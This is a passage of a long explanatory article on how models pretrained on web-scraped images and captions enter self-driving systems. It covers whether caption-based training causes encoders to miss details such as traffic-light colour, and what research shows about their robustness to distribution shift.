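# Using models pretrained on web-scraped data in self-driving cars and other safety-critical systems

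## Where do web-trained models enter a self-driving system?

A self-driving car's software turns measurements from cameras, and usually from radar and laser scanners (lidar) too, into a path for the vehicle to follow. For years engineers trained the vision parts of that software from scratch, on driving footage that people had labelled by hand. Many now start with a model already trained on billions of pictures and captions from the public web, then adapt it to driving. They do this mainly because the web has plenty of pictures of things a fleet of test cars may never film, such as a burning lorry or an escaped horse. The worry is that the robustness of such a model depends on how its makers collected and filtered the data, so a model that scores well on a benchmark may not perform as well in traffic.

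### How the models learn

Web-scraped data are images and text that software collects from public web pages, mostly without anyone labelling them. The text is often alt-text, the short description that a page's author attaches to an image. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen et al., 2025) describes a widely used Google model trained on WebLI, a collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages. Its developers drew 90% of the image-text pairs from English web pages and 10% from non-English pages, and they filtered the data to reduce biases linked to sensitive attributes. Choosing what to keep, drop, pair or weight before training is called curation.

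Pretraining is the first, general round of training on a very large dataset. Fine-tuning is a further round on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as finding pedestrians in dashcam footage. The part of a model that engineers most often carry over from pretraining to fine-tuning is the encoder, which turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai et al., 2023) describes encoders that take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and return as few as 768. Later parts of a system work from the embedding, so they can't use any detail that the encoder drops. Engineers who train only these later parts and leave the encoder's weights unchanged are using frozen features.

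The best-known method for training such an encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 and which gave its name to a family of later models. It uses two encoders, one for images and one for text. At each step, the training program takes a batch of captioned images and computes an embedding for every image and caption. *No Filter* (2024), a study of cultural diversity in models of this kind, describes the aim as scaling every embedding to length one and aligning each image with its own caption. The program adjusts both encoders slightly so that the embeddings of matching pairs move closer together and those of mismatched pairs move apart. After billions of pairs, a photograph of a bus has an embedding close to that of the words "a photo of a bus". A user can then sort pictures into categories nobody labelled by comparing the pictures' embeddings with those of the category descriptions.

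DINO, a training method from Meta, doesn't need captions. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025), a survey by two engineers at the robotaxi company Zoox, describes it as self-distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to match the embeddings of another (the teacher), whose weights slowly follow the student's. The two networks receive different crops and recolourings of the same picture, and the student must still match the teacher's embedding. The pictures may still come from the web, but a DINO encoder groups them by what stays the same after cropping and recolouring, while a CLIP encoder groups them by what people write about them.

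A vision-language model (VLM) joins an image encoder to a language model, so that it takes in pictures and text and answers in text. NVIDIA's model card *Cosmos-Reason2-8B* describes a VLM for robots and vehicles that works in the usual way. An encoder and a small network (a "projector") turn video into units that the language model can process along with a typed question. The card's sample question is whether it is safe to turn right.

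To make a VLM drive a car, developers extend it into a vision-language-action model (VLA), which outputs a path. At Waymo, Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *EMMA* by fine-tuning Google's VLM Gemini on driving logs. The model receives surround-view video, a command such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions written as text. It writes the car's next positions as text too, in ordinary decimal numbers. It is trained to predict where the car in the log went next, so this part of the training needs no human labels.

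NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes another approach. A VLM first produces a short written explanation and a coarse plan. A separate decoder turns these into a trajectory of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart. The decoder works in accelerations and curvatures, which keeps the trajectory within what a car can physically do.

All of these models face distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. A stop sign in a web photograph tends to be large, sharp and near the middle, because somebody chose to photograph it. A car's camera may capture the same sign as a few dozen pixels at the edge of the frame, in rain at dusk. Accuracy often drops in such conditions, but the model's confidence score may not. USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* (2025) reports on a workshop where Eren Aydemir, who leads perception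 development at the truck maker Ford Otosan, said that deep-learning models in general tend to be overconfident even when wrong, especially in poor light or fog, or when something blocks the view.

### Four places for the model

The more steps there are between a web-trained model and the steering, the less harm its mistakes can do. The least risky place to use one is in the data centre, where developers search and label recorded footage. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, built its AFM-1 model for this work. *Introducing Scale's Automotive Foundation Model* (2023) explains that AFM-1 applies CLIP's link between words and images to single objects in a street scene, so an engineer can type "emergency vehicle" and retrieve clips that contain one. Scale AI trained it on millions of densely labelled street images, which makes it much more specialised for driving than plain CLIP. Even so, the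 company warned that it had not built AFM-1 for safety-critical use, in which a self-driving car would act directly on the model's outputs, and recommended it for curation, pretraining, evaluation and other work off the vehicle.

A failure here does not cause an immediate crash. If the search misses half the ambulances, the next training set has too few of them. If the labeller marks a person in a wheelchair as street furniture, the driving model learns the same error. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes several such routes to failure. In one, the training data lacks accident scenes or extreme weather, so the model cannot interpret such scenes and fails on the road. These routes are inferred from a literature review, not from crash investigations, but the mechanism is fairly ordinary. Errors are harder to spot when the same model also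 labels the test set, because the test labels then contain the same mistakes.

Distillation makes the data centre a less sheltered place than it looks. In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher, because the large one will not fit in a car. Sathyam and Li give the standard objective:

L = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer i and qᵢ is the student's. The sum reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, whether or not the teacher is right. Developers usually add a second objective that trains the student towards the true labels. But rare scenes, which are the reason for using a large teacher, often lack such labels.

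Developers can put a web-trained encoder into the car's perception software, which finds and classifies what is around the vehicle. They can freeze the encoder or fine-tune it. When it fails, the car may miss a cyclist or mistake a lorry's white side for sky, and the planning software then computes a path that would be sensible only if the perceived scene were correct. If a frozen encoder gives two images the same embedding, later layers that work from the embedding alone cannot tell them apart, however much driving data they are trained on. Fine-tuning loosens that limit, but developers have to measure by how much.

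Such an encoder can enter a driving system through several earlier models, which makes it hard to trace. NVIDIA built Alpamayo 1.5, the second model in its Alpamayo series, on Cosmos-Reason2, according to the model card *Alpamayo-1.5-10B*. NVIDIA derived Cosmos-Reason2-8B from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose VLM from the Chinese company Alibaba. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that Qwen3-VL's image encoder started from the published SigLIP 2 weights, and SigLIP 2 learned from WebLI's alt-texts. A carmaker that adapts Alpamayo 1.5 therefore inherits a decision about how much of SigLIP 2's training data came from English web pages. Every company along the way trained the model further, and the chain alone does not show how much of the original remains.

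A VLM can also send the planner a signal about what a scene means. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead while the lane beside it is clear. Geometry alone would let the car drive past, but the VLM's signal makes it take another route or turn round. If the signal is missing, the car may treat the fire as an obstacle with free space next to it. If the signal is false, the car stops or turns round unnecessarily, which is mostly a nuisance, but a sudden stop on a fast road can be dangerous. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company limits VLMs to this role because they are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness when they work alone.

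The riskiest arrangement is a VLA that produces the path itself, as EMMA and Alpamayo-R1 do. No separate planner weighs the model's output against other information, so an error in reading the scene becomes an error in where the car goes, unless a later check rejects the path. Wu and colleagues list misread signs, sudden swerves and phantom braking for invented objects as possible errors. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models with trillions of parameters "still hallucinate". He was speaking about competitors that rely on a single end-to-end model, so he is not a neutral source. At the USC workshop in October 2025, a panel with members from Qualcomm, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman similarly agreed that models of the ChatGPT type were not yet adequate for autonomous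 vehicles. That opinion was about language models and is now a year old.

Slowness is a weaker objection to VLAs than it was. NVIDIA ran Alpamayo-R1 in a car on city streets and measured 99 milliseconds from input to path, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres. Waymo's remark about slowness may well hold for the large VLMs it uses, but not necessarily for a smaller model designed for driving.

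### Who uses what in late 2026

Waymo is the clearest example of a company using a model with web origins in driverless cars that carry passengers. Its foundation model has two branches. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The other, called the Driving VLM, was trained using Gemini and fine-tuned on Waymo's own driving data. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Waymo also uses the word "hints", but this understates the Driving VLM's role, since the decoder uses its output to generate the path. Waymo's design therefore falls between a VLM that advises and a VLA that drives.

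The full-size models are too big to run in the car, so Waymo distils them into smaller ones with a matching structure. A separate onboard layer checks the resulting paths. Waymo has not said how much of Gemini the smaller models retain, or how often the VLM branch changes what the car does. Its two posts do not list the data used to train Gemini, and the EMMA paper mentions only "internet-scale datasets" for models of this class. Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles, but that record reflects the whole vehicle, including its lidar, radar, maps and checks, and cannot be credited to the web-trained part.

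The same foundation model also underlies Waymo's simulator and its Critic, the software that evaluates the driving. Sharing a model is efficient, but a blind spot inherited from pretraining could appear in both the driving software and the Critic.

EMMA is different, though reports sometimes confuse the two. Hwang and colleagues listed obstacles to using it on the road: it could not combine cameras with lidar or radar, testing it properly required computationally intensive simulation, and it needed more computing power than conventional models. The Understanding AI newsletter article *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* calls it a research prototype, which is consistent with Hwang and colleagues' account.

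In an overview of Alpamayo updated in August 2026, NVIDIA is just as firm that the published models are teachers that run in the cloud and that only distilled students are meant for the car. The largest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, needs more memory than NVIDIA's in-car computer has, peaking at about 70 gigabytes with seven cameras against the computer's 64. NVIDIA released the model for commercial use on 4 August and also promotes it as an automatic labeller for carmakers' own footage, so one model can serve as both labeller and teacher. NVIDIA keeps the model's driving data private. It consists of roughly 115,000 hours of video and more than a billion images.

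NVIDIA's statements differ on when Alpamayo will reach customers. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January that a Mercedes-Benz with Alpamayo would be on the road in the first quarter. In its August overview, NVIDIA instead expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027. The overview also leaves Mercedes-Benz off its list of organisations connected with Alpamayo, which names Lucid, JLR, Uber and the research group Berkeley DeepDrive. The August estimate is safer to rely on because it is later and more cautious. Marco Pavone, who directs NVIDIA's research on autonomous vehicles, has also warned against treating Alpamayo's more than 600,000 downloads as evidence of production use.

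NVIDIA lists XPeng and Li Auto, two Chinese carmakers, as partners for its DRIVE computers and vehicle platform. It cautions against assuming that the listed partners use Alpamayo, and you can't tell which pretrained model a company runs from whose chips it buys.

Even less is publicly known about Tesla and the British company Wayve. Understanding AI reports that both, like Waymo, control their cars with a model trained end to end, meaning that a single training process adjusts everything from camera input to driving output. Tesla has long presented video from its customers' cars as a major advantage. To tell whether web data played a part at either company, an outsider would still need to know which weights the training started from. They could be random or come from an encoder that has already learned from a billion captions, and even a developer with a very large fleet may choose the encoder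 because it is cheaper.

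## Why might a model trained on web captions overlook a red traffic light?

Training on captions rewards an encoder for keeping information that helps match a picture with its caption. People who post a dashcam picture rarely mention the traffic light in it, so the training does little to make the encoder record whether the light was red or green. In the 2021 blog post *Why I Wouldn't Trust OpenAI's CLIP to Drive My Car*, Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford concluded from this that he wouldn't want a CLIP-like model in his autonomous car. The argument describes fairly well what caption training encourages, but it is weaker as a prediction about red lights, because colour is one of the things such models pick up best.

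### Gal's argument

Gal starts with the example of a classifier that should answer "dog" wherever the dog appears in a picture. Engineers can achieve this in two ways. They can build the model from convolutions, layers whose output does not change (with some caveats) when the dog moves across the picture. Gal calls this a hard invariance. Because it is part of the architecture, it also covers positions that never occurred in training. Alternatively, engineers can collect many pictures of dogs in different places and have people label them all "dog". The model then learns a soft invariance, a habit of treating images alike although they differ in some respect.

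A soft invariance is reliable only within the range of the training data. If every dog in the training set appears in the lower half of the frame, the model learns to ignore a dog's position within that half, but nobody can be sure how it will respond to a dog in the upper half.

Web captions produce soft invariances that nobody chose. People write "I took a picture of my dog" wherever the dog is. Since CLIP's training draws each picture towards its caption, pictures that share a caption also move towards each other. Gal thinks much of CLIP's robustness also comes from this effect. If people call a sketch of a banana a banana, the encoder learns to place sketches near photographs.

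A dashcam picture might have the caption "I took a picture of a black car in front of me". The frame also contains clouds, a pedestrian about to cross and the red light that made the driver stop. Across many such pictures, the black car and the caption stay the same, while the light is sometimes red and sometimes green. Training pulls the embeddings of all these pictures to the same place, so the encoder learns to disregard the pedestrian and the colour of the light. A classifier that uses these embeddings then has no information about either.

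Gal adds that he and his colleagues tried CLIP on red and green lights and got "very bad performance". He does not give the accuracy, the number of images or the method, so it is unclear whether they compared pictures with typed descriptions or trained a classifier on the embeddings. These two tests can give very different results.

Gal calls the dashcam example simplistic. In a large collection, some captions of near-identical scenes will mention the red light or the pedestrian. Training has to balance all these captions against each other, so the resulting embedding is more complicated than in his example. He aims his criticism at models that engineers use as fixed feature extractors, and he raises quick tuning afterwards as a possible way to recover lost information. He says he objects to how people curate massive datasets, not to their size.

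### What the contrastive loss does

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, give the contrastive loss for K image-caption pairs, which in slightly simpler notation is:

L = −(1/2K) Σᵢ [ log( exp(s(xᵢ,tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ,tⱼ)/τ) ) + log( exp(s(xᵢ,tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xⱼ,tᵢ)/τ) ) ]

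Here s(xᵢ,tⱼ) is the similarity between the embeddings of image i and caption j. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates a good match from a slightly worse one. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i from all K captions, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption i.

The numerators contain s(xᵢ,tᵢ), so training pulls each image towards its caption. Suppose image 1 shows a black car at a red light, image 2 shows the same car at a green light, and both have the caption t, "a black car in front of me". Training raises both s(x₁,t) and s(x₂,t), which pulls the two images towards the same point. The denominators push both images away from unrelated captions, such as "my lunch today", but this doesn't separate the two images from each other.

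If both images are in the same batch, their shared caption appears twice, once for each image. Each time, the second fraction pulls the matching image toward the caption and pushes the other away. Each image is therefore pulled once and pushed once, and these effects balance when the two images are equally close to the caption.

### How much is a rare mention worth?

An invented example puts a number on Gal's caveat about mixed captions. Take pictures in which a traffic light is red or green with equal probability, and suppose that 2% of captions correctly name the colour, whichever it is. Someone who has not read the caption lacks 1 bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. The caption supplies the whole bit in 2% of cases and nothing in the other 98%:

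I(colour; caption) = 1 − (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0) = 0.02 bit

I stands for mutual information, the average amount that one thing reveals about another. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced this type of loss under the name InfoNCE, shows that lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the paired items. An encoder can therefore gain about 0.02 bit per picture by recording the light's colour. If cars and buses are equally common and every caption names the one ahead, recording the type of vehicle gains a full bit, fifty times as much. The gain from the light is also limited to pictures that contain one, so if those make up one picture in a thousand, the average over the whole dataset is 0.00002 bit.

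That weak incentive doesn't prove that training erases the colour. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows that an ideal contrastive model scores each pairing by its pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often the two items occur together than they would by chance. In the example, the caption "red light" is twice as likely for a picture of a red light as for these pictures in general, which gives a score of +1 bit. The caption "green light" never occurs with that picture. The scores are reversed for a picture of a green light. An encoder that gave both pictures the same embedding could not produce both sets of scores, so an ideal encoder has to keep the colour.

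A real encoder has limited capacity, so it may leave out the colour of a traffic light in favour of the thousands of details that captions mention more often. But a million pictures of traffic lights would still come with 20,000 captions that name the colour, which may well be enough for the encoder to learn it.

The 2% is an assumption, and a measurement would be better. Cai and colleagues counted colour words in LAION-400M, an open collection of web images and captions, and found that each colour appears in 2.16% of captions on average. The similarity to the 2% in the example is a coincidence, because they counted all captions, not just those of pictures with traffic lights. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) describes a more suitable measure, the fraction of a picture's main visual facts that the text states. In one of its examples, the caption states four facts out of five,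 a coverage of 0.8. If the main facts of Gal's dashcam picture are the car, the clouds, the pedestrian and the light, its caption states one of the four, a coverage of 0.25.

### What the theory proves

Theoretical work on contrastive learning largely supports Gal on details that captions never mention. For details that captions mention occasionally, the conclusion depends on the version of the loss function studied.

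In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) call an image embedding sufficient if it keeps everything the image shares with its caption, and minimally sufficient if it also keeps as little else as possible. They argue that contrastive training tends towards minimally sufficient embeddings because the caption provides all the supervision for the image. In their example, one caption of a picture mentions boats and a red car, and another mentions boats and a car on a street. An embedding that keeps only what both captions share loses the car's colour.

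They also experimented by adding meaningless identifiers to images and the matching captions, then fine-tuning CLIP and training a smaller model from scratch. Both models came to rely mainly on the identifiers and made little use of other content that the captions described. Two remedies helped, but only partly. The web presumably contains natural shortcuts of this kind, such as a shop sign whose words reappear in the caption.

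Cai and colleagues prove a stronger result, assuming that attributes such as shape, size and colour determine a picture and that its caption reports only some of them. At the optimum, the embedding depends only on attributes that captions report reliably, so it excludes those that captions omit or sometimes get wrong. More data with the same kind of caption doesn't change this. In simulations with independent attributes, a small network recovered the reported attributes from the embeddings almost perfectly (R² close to 1) and the omitted ones hardly at all (R² close to 0). Experiments using photographs of real objects with captions built from templates gave similar results.

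But the theorem concerns a simplified objective, and Cai and colleagues point out that the best solution to that objective isn't necessarily the best for the loss used in practice. The theorem also assumes that captions report a fixed set of attributes, so it doesn't cover a colour that 2% of captions name. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) gives conditions under which CLIP's image embedding keeps everything in the image that helps predict the text, including a rarely named colour.

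An excluded attribute can also be partly predictable from other attributes, as Cai and colleagues found when they made the simulated attributes depend on one another. At a red light there are usually brake lights, stationary cars and people crossing. If captions mention these, a classifier can predict "red" from the embedding even when the embedding contains no information about the light. It might do well in a test on busy junctions but fail at a red light on an empty road.

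### The blind spots that experiments have found

In linguistics, reporting bias is people's habit of leaving out what seems obvious or unimportant. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for it in LAION-2B, a web dataset used to train many OpenCLIP models (open versions of CLIP). They searched the captions for words about position, number, negation and time, and checked samples by hand to see whether the words described the picture. Then they tested five sizes of OpenCLIP on the same four concepts.

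| Skill | Captions that really express it | OpenCLIP accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (left of, under) | 0.1% | 26–31% | 25% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 43–64% | 11% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 12–13% | 25% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 52–59% | 50% |

People score about 100% on all four. The models do best at counting, which captions mention most often, although the counting pictures came from LAION and so were probably in the models' training data. They do worse than chance on negation because they tend to ignore the word "not". A model that does this could match "no pedestrian on the crossing" to a picture with a pedestrian on it.

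Scaling up did not fix this problem. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models and found that more computation steadily improved ordinary object recognition, but improved the handling of negation only slightly and of position and time not at all. *NegVQA* (2025) tested 20 vision-language models on negation and found that performance fell and then rose as model size increased.

Some generative models do much better. Qwen2-VL, a predecessor of the model NVIDIA used to build Cosmos-Reason2, scored 98% on position in Kamath and colleagues' test. The best negation score was only 65%, from OpenAI's o1, though both models are now old. Their makers have not published the training data, so it is unclear why they do better.

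In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched for pairs of images that CLIP embeds almost identically (a cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, places far apart (below 0.6). They turned the differences into 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. A model scored on a pair only if it answered both of the pair's questions correctly, and every VLM they tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

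The pairs show that CLIP can give nearly the same embedding to pictures that look clearly different. They don't show how often this happens, because Tong and colleagues searched for failures. They also don't prove that captions are the cause, although the types of failure, which include orientation, counting and position, are largely the ones we would expect from reporting bias.

Crowded scenes make a red light easier to overlook. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that an image's embedding moves further from the embedding of any one object's name as the number of objects grows. Beyond six to eight objects, the match is about as weak as for an image of random noise. A city junction easily contains more than eight objects, and the traffic light is rarely the largest of them.

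### Colour, and traffic lights themselves

Colour should be easier to learn from captions than position or negation. Kamath and colleagues left it out of their study because colour words are common ("black" alone occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions) and a colour looks much the same on different objects, such as black shoes and a black horse. A model that has learned red from dresses and sports cars may therefore recognise it on a traffic light even if no caption mentions the light. Gal's argument doesn't allow for this kind of transfer. Tong and colleagues found that colour was one of only two kinds of difference, out of nine, on which larger models and more data helped. The best models matched two-thirds of the colour pairs, although there were only 15.

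*Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) tested CLIP on simple coloured shapes against plain backgrounds. When neither the shape nor the background was black, white or grey, CLIP named the shape's colour correctly 83% of the time. When a black, white or grey shape was on a coloured background, it almost always named the background's colour instead. When the name of one colour was printed in another on a white background, CLIP gave the written word in 81% of cases and the colour of the print in 17%.

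*When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) found that CLIP named the colour of an unnaturally coloured vegetable with 80% accuracy when it was the only one in the picture, and less accurately when there were two. A picture of a junction can also contain several coloured objects, and a model has to connect "red" with the signal rather than the brake lights below it.

A traffic light's colour is plain in the pixels. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) describes a simple rule that sorts the light's bright pixels by hue. On 11,318 hand-labelled lights, the rule confused red and green in 0.40% to 1.34% of cases, depending on the subset, though it was less accurate on yellow. The rule needs an outline of the light first, so it doesn't have to find a small signal in a large scene.

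Direct tests of large models show errors but don't isolate the effect of captions. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) checked the traffic-light colour that vision-language-action (VLA) driving models gave in their written reasoning in a simulator. A research model called ORION was right in 54–70% of cases, while two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models mostly scored above 80%. ORION had trained on data from that simulator and the Alpamayo models had not, so unfamiliar graphics can't explain ORION's lower score. All three had also trained on driving data, and the errors could have arisen in the language model even if the image encoder worked well. *V3LMA* (2025) reports that Grounded SAM, a general-purpose model that finds objects from text descriptions, struggled to identify the state of traffic lights, so the paper's driving system used a specialised detector for that task.

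A fair test of Gal's claim would be to train a simple classifier on the frozen encoder's output for pictures that differ only in the colour of the light. Neither his post nor these later tests include that experiment.

### Does the encoder lose the detail, or does the next step fail to use it?

CLIP's image encoder cuts a picture into small squares, called patches, and computes a list of numbers for each, plus one list that summarises the whole picture. CLIP compares only the summary with the caption, but a VLM can use the lists for all the patches.

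Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a VLM that uses the same CLIP encoder with its weights frozen. Each model had to match pairs of pictures with captions that differed only in whether one household object was left or right of another. Guessing would match both pictures correctly in 25% of pairs. CLIP managed 1.9%, but LLaVA-1.5 reached 93.2%, which shows that the encoder's output does contain the objects' positions.

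To find out where, Li and colleagues retrained the VLM with only the summary as its visual input. Accuracy fell to 8.7%, compared with 68.9% for a version trained the same way with all the patches. CLIP scored 1.9% after fine-tuning on LLaVA-1.5's data with the encoder still frozen. A likely explanation is that the loss acts directly only on the summary, so the patches can keep details that no caption mentions.

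An image embedding may contain a detail even if it poorly matches text describing that detail. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings could detect an object with an unusual combination of colour and shape. Their accuracy stayed above 80% with up to 35 objects in the picture. If Gal compared pictures with typed phrases such as "a red traffic light", CLIP could have done very badly even though a trained classifier could have detected the colour from the image embeddings.

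So Gal went too far in saying that the embeddings throw away all the information that the captions leave out. But patches don't preserve everything either. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 scored 36% on the questions from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, compared with 14% for CLIP and 25% for guessing. That improvement over CLIP is much smaller than the one for left and right. Tong and colleagues found that VLMs built on CLIP's encoder tend to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP.

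Small objects pose a further problem. The encoder in this comparison takes a picture 336 pixels wide and cuts it into 576 patches, each 14 pixels across. If software shrinks a camera frame from 1,920 pixels to that width, a lamp 20 pixels across becomes 3.5 pixels, a quarter of the width of one patch. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) gives an example in which a VLM misidentified a small, distant red light as green, but after further training focused on the light and identified it correctly. One picture is limited evidence, but developers who give the encoder larger images or close-up crops are at least addressing the loss of detail.

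### Better captions, or none

If captions omit the traffic light, developers could write captions that include it. Kamath and colleagues asked people to describe the same 100 pictures under different instructions. Under the standard instructions from COCO, a widely used captioning dataset, 2% of captions contained a true negation and 2% contained temporal information. When the instructions asked for both, 52% and 44% did. Asking for longer captions or for one kind of information did not produce the other kinds. A developer who wants every caption to include the state of the lights would probably have to ask for it explicitly.

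This works less well for unforeseen hazards, which nobody can put on a list of instructions.

Synthetic captions, which another model writes, are cheaper but have the same weakness. Kamath and colleagues examined the training data of LLaVA-1.5, much of which came from GPT-4. About 12% of the texts contained counting words, but only 6% counted something visible in the picture. Many of the rest were wrong. Richer data helps somewhat. When they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on a set in which 39% of the examples involved counting, its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% for a set of the same size in which 6.9% did. They did not pretrain a model from scratch on better captions, so the full benefit is unknown.

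Developers can also use an encoder trained without captions, such as DINOv2. *DINOv2* (2023) reports results competitive with OpenCLIP on most of the classification tests it used. When Tong and colleagues mixed DINOv2's features into a VLM, the model answered more of their questions about visual detail correctly but became worse at following written instructions. The decline was sharp once DINOv2 supplied 87.5% of the mixture. They got a better compromise by feeding the language model both sets of features side by side.

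Models trained without captions can also miss small details. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) reports that frozen embeddings lose the signs of small lesions in X-rays. The encoders it tested include some from the DINO family, which are trained without captions. A distant traffic light poses a similar problem, since it also occupies a tiny part of an image that the encoder condenses into one list of numbers.

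DINO-type training also creates its own soft invariances, because its recoloured pictures make the encoder less sensitive to some changes of colour. Anyone who chose such an encoder to preserve the colour of traffic lights would need to check how strongly its developers altered the colours during training.

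## Are web-trained models robust, or have they already seen the test conditions?

Web-trained models have largely seen the test conditions already, though rarely the exact test pictures. A CLIP model trained only on photographs was less than half as accurate on drawings and paintings as one trained on an ordinary sample of web images. But familiarity doesn't fully explain their robustness, because the best web-trained models also cope with artificial distortions that hardly ever occur online. A carmaker needs to know whether, and how often, the training data covered the road conditions its cars will face.

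### What counts as robust

Researchers usually test image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories, with a separate test set. To study distribution shift, they also test the models on different pictures of the same kinds of object. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs gathered in nearly the same way as the originals. ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds and from odd angles. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions.

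A model may do well on the second test simply because it is good at recognising objects in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models and found that accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. They defined effective robustness as the accuracy that remains after allowing for this:

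ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test. The function β gives the shifted accuracy of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated it by fitting a straight line to the scores of ordinary models, after converting each accuracy x to ln(x/(1−x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

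In their example, model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose the line predicts shifted scores of 68% for A and 80% for B (these two figures are invented). Then A has an effective robustness of +7 percentage points and B has −4. A is more robust in this sense, but B recognises more pictures on both tests. B would therefore be the better choice for a car, provided the shifted test resembles real driving conditions.

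In one test, Taori and colleagues checked whether models keep giving the right answer across neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to people. Models trained to resist deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. But for standard models of one common design, this training improved consistency while lowering accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points.

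Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points of accuracy when tested on ImageNetV2 instead of ImageNet, while OpenAI's CLIP models, released in 2021, lost about 6, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. CLIP had not been trained on ImageNet's labels, and years of work on training techniques had produced no comparable gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. CLIP was also the first such model to learn from captions on a large scale, so it was natural to suspect that language had made its vision more robust.

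### Captions, scale or the pictures themselves?

Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kinds of pictures in it, learning from captions, using text descriptions at test time, and the contrastive loss. Earlier experiments had already given evidence against size. Training a model on a random part of a dataset lowers its accuracy on both tests but leaves the model on the same line.

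To isolate the effect of the captions, the researchers needed pictures with both category labels and text written by ordinary users. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Then they trained one model on the pictures and text with CLIP's method and another on the same pictures with category labels. The CLIP model followed roughly the same line as ordinary ImageNet models, so the captions added almost no effective robustness.

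Fang and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse, using 15 million captioned Flickr pictures from a dataset called YFCC. They pretrained an encoder on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier, labeling a picture with a category whenever the category's name appeared in the caption. This classifier performed about as well as a CLIP model trained on the same data. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse pictures. Captions helped indirectly, by letting developers use a wide range of pictures without paying people to label them.

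That conclusion does not address Gal's argument about red lights. The tests measured how well models identify the main object in a picture, and in 94% of the Flickr pictures the text contained the name of the ImageNet category. A test of details that captions leave out could have produced a different result.

A diverse set of pictures might teach a model general features that carry over to unfamiliar conditions, or it might simply include the test conditions. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on data from six web sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit, Flickr and the stock-image site Shutterstock. Their results fit the second explanation rather well. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, perhaps because stock-image sites sell illustrations as well as photographs, while Reddit gave the highest effective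 robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

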